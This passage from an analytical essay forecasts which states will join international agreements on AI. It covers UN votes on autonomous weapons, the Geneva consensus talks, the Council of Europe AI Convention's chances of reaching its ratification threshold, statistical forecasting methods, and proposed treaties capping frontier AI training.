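A yes vote also commits a government to very little. In 2025 the Assembly encouraged more discussion and called on the states negotiating in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Even a government that doubts the need for a treaty can vote for that. The treaty banning nuclear weapons illustrates the gap between voting and joining. In December 2025, 119 states voted for a resolution urging all states to join it, but only 95 had signed it and 74 had become parties, eight years after it opened for signature.

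### Three resolutions on one day

On the day the Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, it also voted on resolutions about military AI in general and AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. All three resolutions are non-binding and the same delegates voted on them, so differences in the votes must come mainly from the subject and the wording. The nine nuclear-armed states are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

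| Resolution | Yes–no–abstain | Nuclear-armed states voting no or abstaining | Other UN members voting no or abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 167–5–5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 6 of 184 (3%) |
| Autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | 5 of 9 (56%) | 8 of 184 (4%) |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | 9 of 9 (100%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |

Nuclear-armed states resisted all three more than other states did, and none supported the one about their own arsenals. This fits the idea that governments resist most where they would lose the most freedom.

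The nuclear vote also helps separate sovereignty costs from depth. The Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, which Britain, France and the United States had already promised in a joint statement in 2022. Complying would have required nothing new of them, yet all three voted no. They most likely didn't want the Assembly making demands about their nuclear forces, although they may also have disliked the resolution's reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

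### What the consensus rule does in Geneva

The talks that could produce a treaty take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At their Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, they tried to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

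Most of those who spoke wanted a treaty. JURIST reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, and that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, leaves out the second group. A government that is only open to negotiating may well not join the resulting treaty, so 98 is best read as an upper limit on current support.

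The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. With both opposed, the parties gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General had urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023), a date they will miss by at least two years.

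Under a consensus rule, the number of supporters is a poor guide to the outcome. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. In practice, governments' decisions are not independent, because few want to be the only one objecting, so the outcome depends on the handful willing to object alone. A forecaster learns more from carefully estimating the American and Russian positions than from finding 11% more supporters.

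The consensus rule also makes agreement look broader than it is, because an opponent's best course is often to keep negotiating, soften the wording and then accept it. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They included governments that would block binding negotiations eleven weeks later. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that Nicole van Rooijen, who runs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken that text.

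Consensus can also hide opponents, because a government with private doubts can let the United States and Russia object and never state its own position. At least 30 parties to the CCW are not among the 98 states on the campaign's list, and press reports of the conference name only a few of them. If the United States and Russia dropped their opposition, some new objectors would probably appear.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to agree on strong rules for anti-personnel mines and later for cluster munitions, groups of willing states negotiated separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The venue therefore largely determines which states join. A separate treaty can be stricter than a CCW agreement because it doesn't need to be acceptable to Russia and the United States, but the main military powers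 will probably stay out.

### Do states with more to lose prefer voluntary rules?

Military spending is a rough measure of how much a state stands to lose from limits on weapons. The table compares the 15 countries with the largest military budgets in 2024, as estimated by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, with the other 178 UN members. It uses their votes on autonomous weapons in December 2025 and the list of 45 endorsers from A Coruña.

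| Group | Voted no or abstained on autonomous weapons | Endorsed the A Coruña text |
|---|---|---|
| 15 largest military spenders | 6 (40%) | 8 (53%) |
| Other 178 UN members | 7 (4%) | 37 (21%) |

Big spenders were ten times as likely as other states to withhold support from the UN resolution, and more than twice as likely to endorse the voluntary text. At first sight, this is what the sovereignty-cost explanation predicts.

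The pattern does not hold for individual states, because the six and the eight are different countries. The United States, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Israel and Poland neither supported the resolution nor endorsed the voluntary text in A Coruña. Germany, Britain, Ukraine, France, Japan, South Korea, Italy and Australia endorsed the text, and none of them opposed the resolution or abstained. India did not withhold support from the resolution, but it did not endorse the text. Türkiye was the only UN member that withheld support from the resolution and endorsed the text.

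Treaty supporters were also fairly willing to accept voluntary rules. Four of the seven states that led the push for a binding protocol in Geneva (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) endorsed the A Coruña text, compared with 41 of the other 186 UN members. Seven states are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign here that states endorse declarations instead of supporting a treaty. The simplest reading is that some governments favour international limits on military AI in any available form, and a smaller group resists them in any form.

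This result comes partly from using the UN vote as a proxy for a state's view of a treaty. Britain, Australia and South Korea didn't oppose the 2025 resolution, but in earlier Geneva rounds they argued against negotiating new binding rules. They also endorsed the American declaration and all three REAIM texts, so they fit the sovereignty-cost explanation well. For predicting whether such a state will ratify a treaty, its delegates' statements in Geneva, where the debate is about law, are a much better guide than its vote in New York.

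### An older study of who supports a ban

Researchers were studying which states support restrictions on autonomous weapons before the UN held any vote on them. Ondřej Rosendorf's "Predictors of Support for a Ban on Killer Robots" (2021) examined which national characteristics go with support for a ban, which it treated as preventive arms control, an attempt to restrict a weapon before armies come to rely on it. At that time, campaigners listed 30 states that had called for a ban. Most were in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and Austria was the only EU member.

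States that have accepted bans on other weapons might be expected to accept a ban on autonomous weapons more readily. In December 2025, 31 UN members were outside the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and seven of them (23%) voted no or abstained on autonomous weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Iran, Saudi Arabia and North Korea. Of the 162 members inside the treaty, six (4%) did so, including Poland, which had already given notice that it was leaving. Membership of the mine treaty therefore helps to predict the vote, although it overlaps heavily with military power.

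The old list of ban supporters is a weaker guide. It named 28 UN members, the Holy See and Palestine. Three of the 28 (11%) abstained in 2025, namely Argentina, China and Nicaragua, compared with 6% of the states that were not on the list. None of the 28 voted no. Seven of them (25%) endorsed the A Coruña text, about the same share as in the whole UN membership (23%). Four of the seven states that led the push in Geneva in 2026 were on the old list, while Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand were not.

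The increase from 30 states to 98 overstates the growth in support, because the first list counts only states that called for a ban, while the second includes states merely willing to negotiate. Even so, support now extends well into Europe, where a 2021 forecast based on the profile of early supporters would probably have underestimated it.

### China and other exceptions

China fits least well with the idea that powerful states prefer voluntary rules. In 2018 its delegates in Geneva said they wanted a binding protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not against developing them. But they defined these weapons very narrowly, as ones that nobody could stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a treaty limited to it would restrict China very little. A state can therefore support a binding treaty and still use narrow definitions to keep its freedom of action.

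China's delegation took a similar position in A Coruña. Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department said that weapons should always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. China then declined to endorse the declaration, which included a weaker version of the principle of human control.

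The official account of Li's remarks gives no reason for this, but Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, offered several in an article summarised by Geopolitechs. Jin wrote that the text was vague, that it could entrench Western dominance, and that China needed room to develop its own military AI while it was catching up. These complaints are in tension, since a text too vague to be worth endorsing would not restrict China much. The last describes sovereignty costs, even though the text is voluntary. Jin's explanation of the American refusal, that Washington wants to keep its lead and make rules only among allies, comes from a rival's press and deserves little weight on its own.

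Pakistan is a different kind of exception. It has nuclear weapons and a large army, yet it was among the first states to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, and it endorsed the A Coruña text. The likely reason is India, which has far more money to spend on such weapons. A treaty that bound both would limit Pakistan's freedom but would also hold back a richer rival. In the simple model of joining, Pakistan gives up a lot of sovereignty but gains more from other states' cooperation. Military power alone does not show whether a state would gain more than it gives up.

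Some states that would give up very little have also withheld support. Burundi voted against all three resolutions in December 2025, and Nicaragua abstained on autonomous weapons and on military AI in general. Neither is likely to build advanced autonomous weapons soon. Both have good relations with Russia, so alignment is a more plausible explanation than concern about limits on their own weapons, although neither needed to vote with Russia to stay on good terms with it.

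Campaigners listed Argentina as a supporter of a ban on autonomous weapons in 2020, but it abstained in 2024 and 2025. Its army had not become much more dependent on such weapons, but Javier Milei had become president in December 2023 and moved the country's foreign policy towards the United States. The American vote also changed after an election. Military budgets and membership of older treaties would have predicted no change in either country's position, so the date of the last change of government was the better predictor for these two countries.

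## Turning the explanations into probabilities

Alignment with China predicted WAICO membership fairly well, and elections came before the American and Argentine shifts on autonomous weapons. To use findings like these, a forecaster has to decide what probability to start from and how far each piece of evidence should move it. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose past cases that resemble the question, such as earlier treaties with the same depositary and the same threshold.
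2. Calculate how often the outcome occurred in those cases. This is the base rate.
3. Adjust for evidence about the particular state, such as a ratification bill in parliament.
4. Allow for states influencing one another or reacting to the same event.
5. Combine the result with forecasts made by other people or other methods.
6. Score the forecast after the deadline.

The forecaster considers the base rate before the details because details are persuasive. Someone who starts with a minister's promise to ratify soon will probably estimate a chance of ratification far higher than the rate at which such promises are kept.

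### Whether a state joins: logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for a yes-or-no outcome. It works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The model adds up each predictor's effect on the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%.

African states' decisions on WAICO give a small example. Six of the 13 states with an AI strategy or draft policy joined, compared with seven of the other 42. A regression with this one predictor gives

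**ln(odds of joining) = −1.61 + 1.46 × S**

where S is 1 for a state with a strategy and 0 for one without. Without a strategy the odds are 0.2, a 17% chance. With one they are 0.86, a 46% chance. These are simply the two rates in the data. Regression becomes useful with several predictors, because it estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed.

In this example, a strategy multiplies the odds of joining by 4.3, but the 95% range runs from 1.1 to 17. The sample of 55 states, 13 of which joined, is too small to show whether the effect is slight or very large.

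A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for every predictor. WAICO has 38 founding members, enough for three or four predictors. Ten of the 30 states that could sign the AI Convention individually have not done so, enough for only one predictor. Only one state and the EU have ratified the convention, too few for a regression on ratifications. A model that includes region, income, regime type, alliances, trade and AI capacity will fit the existing list very closely but will be poor at predicting the next signature.

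Even these limits are generous, because they assume that states decide separately. The 27 EU members all stayed out of WAICO, and counting that as 27 pieces of evidence exaggerates what it shows. If states fall into groups of equal size, statisticians estimate the effective number of observations as

**n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

where n is the number of states, m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members of the same group. With 190 states in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 51.

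There is even less data for estimating how features of the agreements themselves affect whether states join. Pairing the ten main AI instruments with 193 states gives 1,930 rows, but the sample for estimating the effect of legal form is only the ten instruments, two of which are binding. It is better to take that estimate from studies of hundreds of older treaties, such as Spilker and Koubi's, and widen its uncertainty range to allow for the change of subject.

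New datasets about states don't remove the problem. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI. That is nearly as many indicators as countries. Their definition of readiness also includes international cooperation. If a country scores higher for having joined agreements, using its score to predict whether it joins would be circular.

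### What 77.6% accuracy is worth

Surasky (2025), in *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, tried to predict governments' behaviour on AI with machine learning. The predicted outcome was sponsorship of two UN General Assembly resolutions, one on trustworthy AI for sustainable development and one on military AI. For each resolution, a state scored 1 for presenting the draft, 0.5 for co-sponsoring it, 0.25 for adding its name at adoption, and 0 otherwise. Surasky then split the 193 UN members into those with a combined score of 0 or 0.25 and those with 0.5 or more.

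The predictors covered digital infrastructure, the quality of institutions, trade with the United States, China and the EU, and membership of groups such as the G77 and BRICS. A decision tree, which sorts states through a series of yes-or-no questions, classified 77.6% of states correctly. A random forest, which combines many such trees, was right for 74.1%, and a tree that used only the trade figures was right for 62%. Surasky concluded that domestic capacity matters more than trade ties or bloc membership.

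Accuracy means little unless you compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. Surasky doesn't report this baseline, which equals the share of states with that outcome. The table shows how much our judgment of the reported accuracy depends on it.

| Share of states in the larger group | Score of always guessing that group | Gain from the tree | Gain from the random forest | Gain from trade alone |
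|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +27.6 points | +24.1 points | +12 points |
| 60% | 60% | +17.6 points | +14.1 points | +2 points |
| 70% | 70% | +7.6 points | +4.1 points | −8 points |
| 75% | 75% | +2.6 points | −0.9 points | −13 points |

The tree has learned a lot if the groups are about equal in size, but almost nothing if three quarters of states are in one group. Surasky published the dataset, so anyone can check the group sizes.

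The comparisons between models are also shaky. The 77.6% score can't come from testing all 193 states at once, because no whole number of correct answers out of 193 gives that percentage. All three scores do match a test on 58 states (30% of 193), with 45, 43 and 36 correct answers. If Surasky tested the models this way, the tree got two more states right than the random forest, and the tree's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 86%.

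The low ranking for bloc membership also doesn't show that blocs are unimportant. EU members are mostly rich, digitalised democracies, so once a tree has split states by digitalisation and democracy, splitting them by EU membership adds little. The exercise is better evidence for the modest claim that states with capable governments sponsor AI resolutions more often, which agrees with the African figures on WAICO. Ratification, however, requires much more of a government than sponsorship does.

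### When a state joins: survival analysis

A logistic regression on whether states ratified treats a state that took six months the same as one that took ten years. Survival analysis accounts for the timing. It estimates the hazard, which here is the chance that a state ratifies in a given period if it hasn't already. It also includes censored cases, the states that still hadn't ratified when the data end. Averaging only the waits of states that ratified would leave out the slowest states and make ratification look faster than it is.

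Two earlier Council of Europe treaties show how this works. The Lanzarote Convention protects children against sexual exploitation, and the MEDICRIME Convention deals with counterfeit medicines. The Dutch government's website, Overheid.nl, lists every signature and ratification date for both, in *Council of Europe Convention on the Protection of Children against Sexual Exploitation* and *Council of Europe Convention on the counterfeiting of medical products*. All 15 Council of Europe members that have signed the AI Convention also signed Lanzarote, and eight of them signed MEDICRIME before 2020, which gives 23 signatures to follow.

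| Year after signature | Unratified at the start | Ratified during the year | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 38% |

Over the first four years, the states ratified ten times in 74 state-years of waiting, a rate of about 13.5% a year. (A state-year is one state waiting for one year.) Iceland and Liechtenstein signed MEDICRIME in 2011 but had not ratified it by the end of the record, so they count as waiting throughout.

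The jump in year five mostly reflects one episode. Moldova, North Macedonia, Ukraine, Iceland, and Bosnia and Herzegovina all ratified Lanzarote between March and November 2012, and the first four had signed in 2007 or early 2008. The Council of Europe was then pressing governments to ratify as part of its campaign against sexual violence towards children. The cluster is good evidence that states can ratify around the same time, but other treaties won't necessarily have a 38% hazard in their fifth year.

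### Will the AI Convention reach its threshold by the end of 2027?

The convention has two of the five ratifications it needs, from the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Under Article 30, at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count towards those three. The convention therefore needs three more ratifications by 31 December 2027, at least two of them from member states.

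By that date the convention will have been open for nearly 40 months. Six earlier conventions had the same ratification threshold, and the Istanbul Convention on violence against women had a higher one of ten ratifications, including eight from members.

| Convention | Opened | Threshold reached | Months taken | Entered into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime (Budapest) | 23 November 2001 | March 2004 | 28 | 1 July 2004 |
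| Lanzarote | 25 October 2007 | March 2010 | 29 | 1 July 2010 |
| Istanbul | 11 May 2011 | April 2014 | 35 | 1 August 2014 |
| MEDICRIME | 28 October 2011 | September 2015 | 47 | 1 January 2016 |
| Manipulation of sports competitions | 18 September 2014 | May 2019 | 56 | 1 September 2019 |
| Trafficking in human organs | 25 March 2015 | November 2017 | 32 | 1 March 2018 |
| Offences relating to cultural property | 19 May 2017 | December 2021 | 55 | 1 April 2022 |

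Three of the six conventions with the same threshold reached it within 40 months, as did the Istanbul Convention. A Council of Europe (2013) list of treaties up to 2006 has nine more that needed five ratifications, including four from members. Five of these met their threshold within 40 months, three took between four and twelve years, and a convention on voluntary service for young people never met it. Excluding Istanbul, eight of the 15 conventions met their threshold within 40 months, so the base rate for a new convention of this kind is about 50%.

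The AI Convention, however, has fallen behind earlier conventions. After 27 months, the Cybercrime Convention had four ratifications and Lanzarote and MEDICRIME had three each, while the AI Convention has two. The time a treaty took to get from its second ratification to its fifth is a closer comparison, because the AI Convention will have had 14 months to do this by the deadline. Lanzarote took 11 months, the Cybercrime Convention took 17, and MEDICRIME took 26. Fraud Intelligence's *Cybercrime convention now in force* reports that the Cybercrime Convention reached its threshold when Lithuania ratified.

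The second protocol to the Cybercrime Convention also needs five ratifications, according to the Council of Europe, and still had only two in December 2025. It had the same number when Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* counted 40 signatories. Only one of the four treaties would have met the AI Convention's deadline, which suggests a probability of about 25%.

Past conventions also had more potential ratifiers. Three of the first five states to ratify Lanzarote (Greece, Denmark and the Netherlands) were EU members, which don't ratify the AI Convention separately. Of the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed the AI Convention, three had ratified Lanzarote within 40 months of its opening, and two had ratified MEDICRIME in the same time. The AI Convention will have been open for about 40 months at the end of 2027. If these members ratify it at Lanzarote's pace and the EU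 also ratifies, it would have four ratifications by then, one short of the five it needs. At MEDICRIME's pace it would have three.

Non-members could make up the difference, as they have before. MEDICRIME had four ratifications by August 2014, all from members. The fifth came 13 months later from Guinea, a non-member, and brought the treaty into force (Saez, 2015, *Medicrime Convention Against Counterfeit Drugs To Enter Into Force In 2016*).

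### Giving each signatory a probability

The survival table gives a starting ratification rate of 13.5% a year for each member state. Based on signature dates in the Dutch Treaty Database, the AI Convention's 15 member signatories have waited a total of about 26 state-years and only one has ratified, when the starting rate would have produced three or four ratifications. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about 14% of the time, so it justifies lowering the rate, but not drastically. Pooling the two records gives 11 ratifications in 100 state-years, or 11% a year. Over the 13 months from early December 2026 to the deadline, that is just under 12%.

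The next table spreads this average across the 14 remaining members, based on their procedures, their records on earlier treaties and the signs of progress described above. The individual figures are judgements.

| Signatories | Chance each | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Albania, Moldova, Norway | 20% | Albania ratified Lanzarote and MEDICRIME within six months of signing each. Moldova is aligning its law with the EU's. Norway is adopting the AI Act, but took over ten years to ratify Lanzarote. |
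| Montenegro, San Marino, Ukraine | 15% | Montenegro and San Marino ratified Lanzarote within two and a half years of signing. Ukraine has already filed its declarations, and ratified MEDICRIME in ten months. |
| Andorra, Iceland, North Macedonia, United Kingdom | 10% | No visible progress. Britain has an easy procedure, but took ten years to ratify Lanzarote. |
| Armenia, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Switzerland | 5% | Slow records on both earlier treaties, strained relations with European institutions in Georgia's case, and a possible referendum in Switzerland. |
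| Japan, Uruguay (non-members) | 10% | Japan was among the first two states to ratify the second cybercrime protocol. Uruguay signed in September 2025. |
| Canada, Israel (non-members) | 5% | Neither has a general AI law to rely on. |
| United States (non-member) | 0% | The administration opposes commitments of this kind. The true figure is slightly above zero. |

These chances add up to 1.95 expected new ratifications, 1.65 from members and 0.30 from non-members, while the convention needs three.

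To get the probability of reaching the threshold, suppose first that each state decides independently. A computer or a patient person can then multiply out the combinations:

- No member ratifies: 16.8%
- One member ratifies: 32.5%
- Two members ratify: 28.6%
- Three or more members ratify: 22.1%
- At least one non-member ratifies: 26.9%

The convention reaches its threshold if three or more members ratify, or if two members and at least one non-member do:

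**0.221 + 0.286 × 0.269 = 0.298**

The resulting probability is about 30%. Roughly a quarter of that probability comes from the combination of two members and a non-member. The calculation leaves out the ten eligible states that haven't signed. One of them could sign and ratify on the same day, as Malta did with the Lanzarote Convention, but allowing for this adds only about one percentage point.

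### Adding a shared shock

The 2012 cluster of Lanzarote ratifications suggests that states don't ratify independently of one another. A Council of Europe campaign, a new demand on candidates for EU membership or a serious AI scandal could push several governments at once. A simple model has two kinds of year. In a year with such a push, which has a 25% probability, every state's chance is 2.2 times the figure in the table. In other years, it is 0.6 times that figure. This makes states more likely to act in the same year but leaves each state's overall chance unchanged, because 0.25 × 2.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.

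The probability of reaching the threshold is 84% with a push and 10% without one. With a 25% chance of a push, the overall probability is 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 29%.

| Outcome by 31 December 2027 | States independent | Shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| No new ratifications | 12% | 22% |
| Threshold reached | 30% | 29% |
| Five or more new ratifications | 4% | 11% |

Allowing for dependence hardly changes the probability of at least three ratifications. A shared shock makes both very few and very many ratifications more likely, and these effects nearly cancel here because three isn't far above the expected 1.95. If the convention had needed five more ratifications instead of three, assuming independence would have understated the chance almost threefold. It also overstates the chance that at least one state will ratify, giving 88% instead of 78%.

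Dependence matters more once news arrives. If the states are independent, an Albanian ratification in February 2027 doesn't change Montenegro's probability. With a shared shock, that ratification raises the probability that a push is under way from 25% to 55%, and a second raises it to 82%. A forecaster should then raise the probability for every other state, including those that have shown no sign of moving towards ratification.

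The forecast depends most on the overall level of the probabilities. If every state's chance were 1.5 times its value in the table, the calculation that assumes independence would give 57%, and if every chance were 0.6 times its value, it would give 10%. Time spent finding out whether bills are moving in Albania, Moldova and Norway will improve this forecast more than a better model of correlation.

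Averaging the state-by-state figure of 29% with the 25% from earlier treaties gives 27%. The convention is less likely to *enter into force* by the same date, since the last ratification would have to arrive by the end of August. Scaling the chances down to the nine months available cuts the independent calculation from 30% to about 14%.

### Will the United States endorse the next summit declaration?

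Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. A suitable question is whether the United States appears on the Swiss government's list of endorsers 30 days after the summit closes. If the summit produces no declaration, the question is void.

The rate for regular participants is a poor starting point for the Trump administration. The 28 Bletchley states endorsed later texts 87% of the time, but the administration has endorsed one of the three multilateral AI texts put to it at summits since 2025. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration but not the Paris or A Coruña texts. Three cases are too few to take the one-in-three rate literally. Laplace's rule, a correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives two in five, or 40%.

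This figure should depend on the wording of the text. Suppose there is a 45% chance that the Swiss produce something like the New Delhi declaration, with voluntary measures and no mention of the United Nations, and a 55% chance that they produce something closer to the Paris text. If the United States would endorse the first with a probability of 80% and the second with a probability of 20%, the overall chance that it endorses is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2, or 47%. Geneva is the UN's European seat and Switzerland has signed the AI Convention, which are reasons not to put the chance of a New Delhi-style text above 45%.

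Averaging 47% with 40% gives about 44%, so the outcome is still very uncertain. Seeing a draft of the text would improve the forecast more than further analysis. Once the text leaks, the forecast should move to about 80% or 20%. Officials circulated the Paris and New Delhi drafts days before those summits opened, so a forecaster can plan to update in the final week.

### Scoring and combining forecasts

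The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. A forecast of 27% scores 0.27², or 0.07, if the event doesn't happen, and 0.73², or 0.53, if it does. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Unlike accuracy, the score improves when a forecaster is suitably unsure. Of the 28 Bletchley states, 25 (89%) endorsed the ministers' statement in Seoul. A forecaster who then gave each of the 28 an 89% chance of endorsing in Paris and the same chance in New Delhi would have scored 0.124 over the 56 decisions. A forecaster certain that every state would endorse would have scored 0.143. The "same as last time" rule, applied with certainty, would have scored 0.268, worse than answering 50% throughout.

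These comparisons show why a score needs a reference, just as accuracy does. The usual measure is the skill score:

**1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference Brier score)**

The reference is normally a forecast that gives every state the base rate. A forecaster who scored 0.10 on those 56 decisions would have a skill of 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.124, or about 19%. A skill of zero means the extra research added nothing, and a negative skill means it made the forecast worse than the base rate.

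One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events given a 27% chance should happen about a quarter of the time, so the 27% forecast could be sound even if the AI Convention reaches its threshold in 2027. Checking a forecaster's probabilities takes dozens of questions. The questions also need to be reasonably independent, since forecasts on 14 questions about whether each member will ratify could all be wrong in the same year if there is a push for ratification.

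Combining forecasts helps partly because the squared error of the average forecast is never higher than the average of the individual squared errors, whichever way the event turns out. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 40%, and the event doesn't happen. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10, while the average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.09. The gain is larger when the forecasters disagree more, so it helps to combine people or methods that use different evidence, rather than several analysts who have read the same commentary.

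Public forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open combine many people's probabilities and publish the result. There seems to be no public set of resolved questions about which states would join the AI Convention or WAICO, so the platforms have no track record on this subject to use as a reference. A platform's probability for a new question is still worth including in an average, after checking the question's resolution source. For example, a question on whether the AI Convention would reach its threshold by the end of 2025 should have resolved as no, but an administrator who relied on Werner's mistaken update of August 2025 would have resolved it as yes and given every careful forecaster a bad score.

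## Forecasting agreements that have not been written yet

Some of the agreements that forecasters most want to know about have no text. There is no official draft of a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems, and the governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have not decided whether their text will be binding. A forecaster has to estimate what such an agreement will require before estimating who will join it:

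**P(state joins) = sum, over all designs, of P(design) × P(state joins, given that design)**

One of the designs is always "no agreement by the deadline", under which nobody can join.

### Design features that change who joins

A limit on the computing power used to train AI would fall almost entirely on the few countries whose companies train the largest models. Kenya would give up little by accepting one, while the United States would be making a very deep commitment. Bernauer and colleagues found that numerical targets cut ratifications of environmental treaties by about 30% on average, but an average would not show a split like this. Middle powers that hope to build large models might also object, because a cap would preserve the current ranking. India has refused to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 on similar grounds.

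Inspection should discourage states with secrets to protect from joining and attract states that expect their rivals to cheat. Monitoring had no clear effect on which states ratified environmental treaties, but this is weak evidence about AI agreements because an inspector checking fish catches learns little of military value.

Requiring a minimum number of parties before a treaty takes effect protects early joiners from carrying the burden alone, but it matters which states count toward the minimum. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States and China. More than 175 states have ratified, which is a small commitment while the treaty is not in force, but several of the 44 have not. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed ratification by any 50 states and entered into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed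 state. Naming the leading states assures each that the treaty will bind its rivals too, but also gives each a veto over its entry into force.

Exit clauses should attract governments that expect to change their minds. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compared the exit terms of treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most cover withdrawal by a single state, and several allow it if "extraordinary events" have put that state's supreme interests at risk. States have seldom used these clauses. North Korea is the only one to have invoked the NPT's, while the United States left a missile defence treaty in 2002 and has twice given notice under the Paris climate agreement. Finke does not estimate how many members an exit clause gains, so an effect on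 participation is plausible but its size is unknown.

Benefits reserved for members attract states that can't get the same thing elsewhere. In the environmental studies, assistance for developing countries was the feature most strongly linked to ratification. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but this benefit became less exclusive in 2008, when the states that control nuclear exports exempted India without requiring it to join. Such benefits would do little to attract the United States or China, which would be supplying them.

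### Two proposals for limits on frontier AI

The most detailed draft so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it is safe to do so, which the researchers think could take decades.

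The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24, so companies had already exceeded the proposed limit. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. The agreement would also restrict research on better training methods, which would let developers get around a limit on computing power.

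Scher and colleagues make four assumptions about governments' incentives:

- In mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, but leaders who understood the danger would find the political will.
- The United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, because a Chinese company would then catch up.
- Each of the two would suspect the other of hiding chips, so each would need its own means of checking.
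- Together they could bring in nearly every other state, by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, by imposing sanctions.

The last assumption has some support. The NPT has 190 parties, although France and China, two of its five recognised nuclear powers, joined only in 1992. But fewer than half of the UN's members endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required far less, even though the United States and China both did.

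Finke starts from a similar cap and asks how it should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, while some states with weaker AI industries stay out, and recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest time in which a company has built a frontier data centre. This notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke also warns that states would be less likely to enter an agreement that let a council of experts decide when the risk had fallen far enough.

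Other things being equal, Washington and Beijing should find a five-year term with an exit easier to accept than an open-ended halt. But Finke generously assumes that both governments would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, and would agree that unrestricted AI would bring large and lasting economic growth. Finke supports the first assumption by noting that leading AI figures in both countries signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and that states willing to negotiate such a treaty would probably share the concern. These assumptions are a reasonable basis for designing a treaty, but they take for granted what a forecaster most needs to predict, and scientists' signatures are weak evidence of what their governments believe.

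Finke also assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A narrower gap would leave the United States with a smaller lead to give up in an agreement, but also less time to react if China cheats.

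### Would the leading states let inspectors in?

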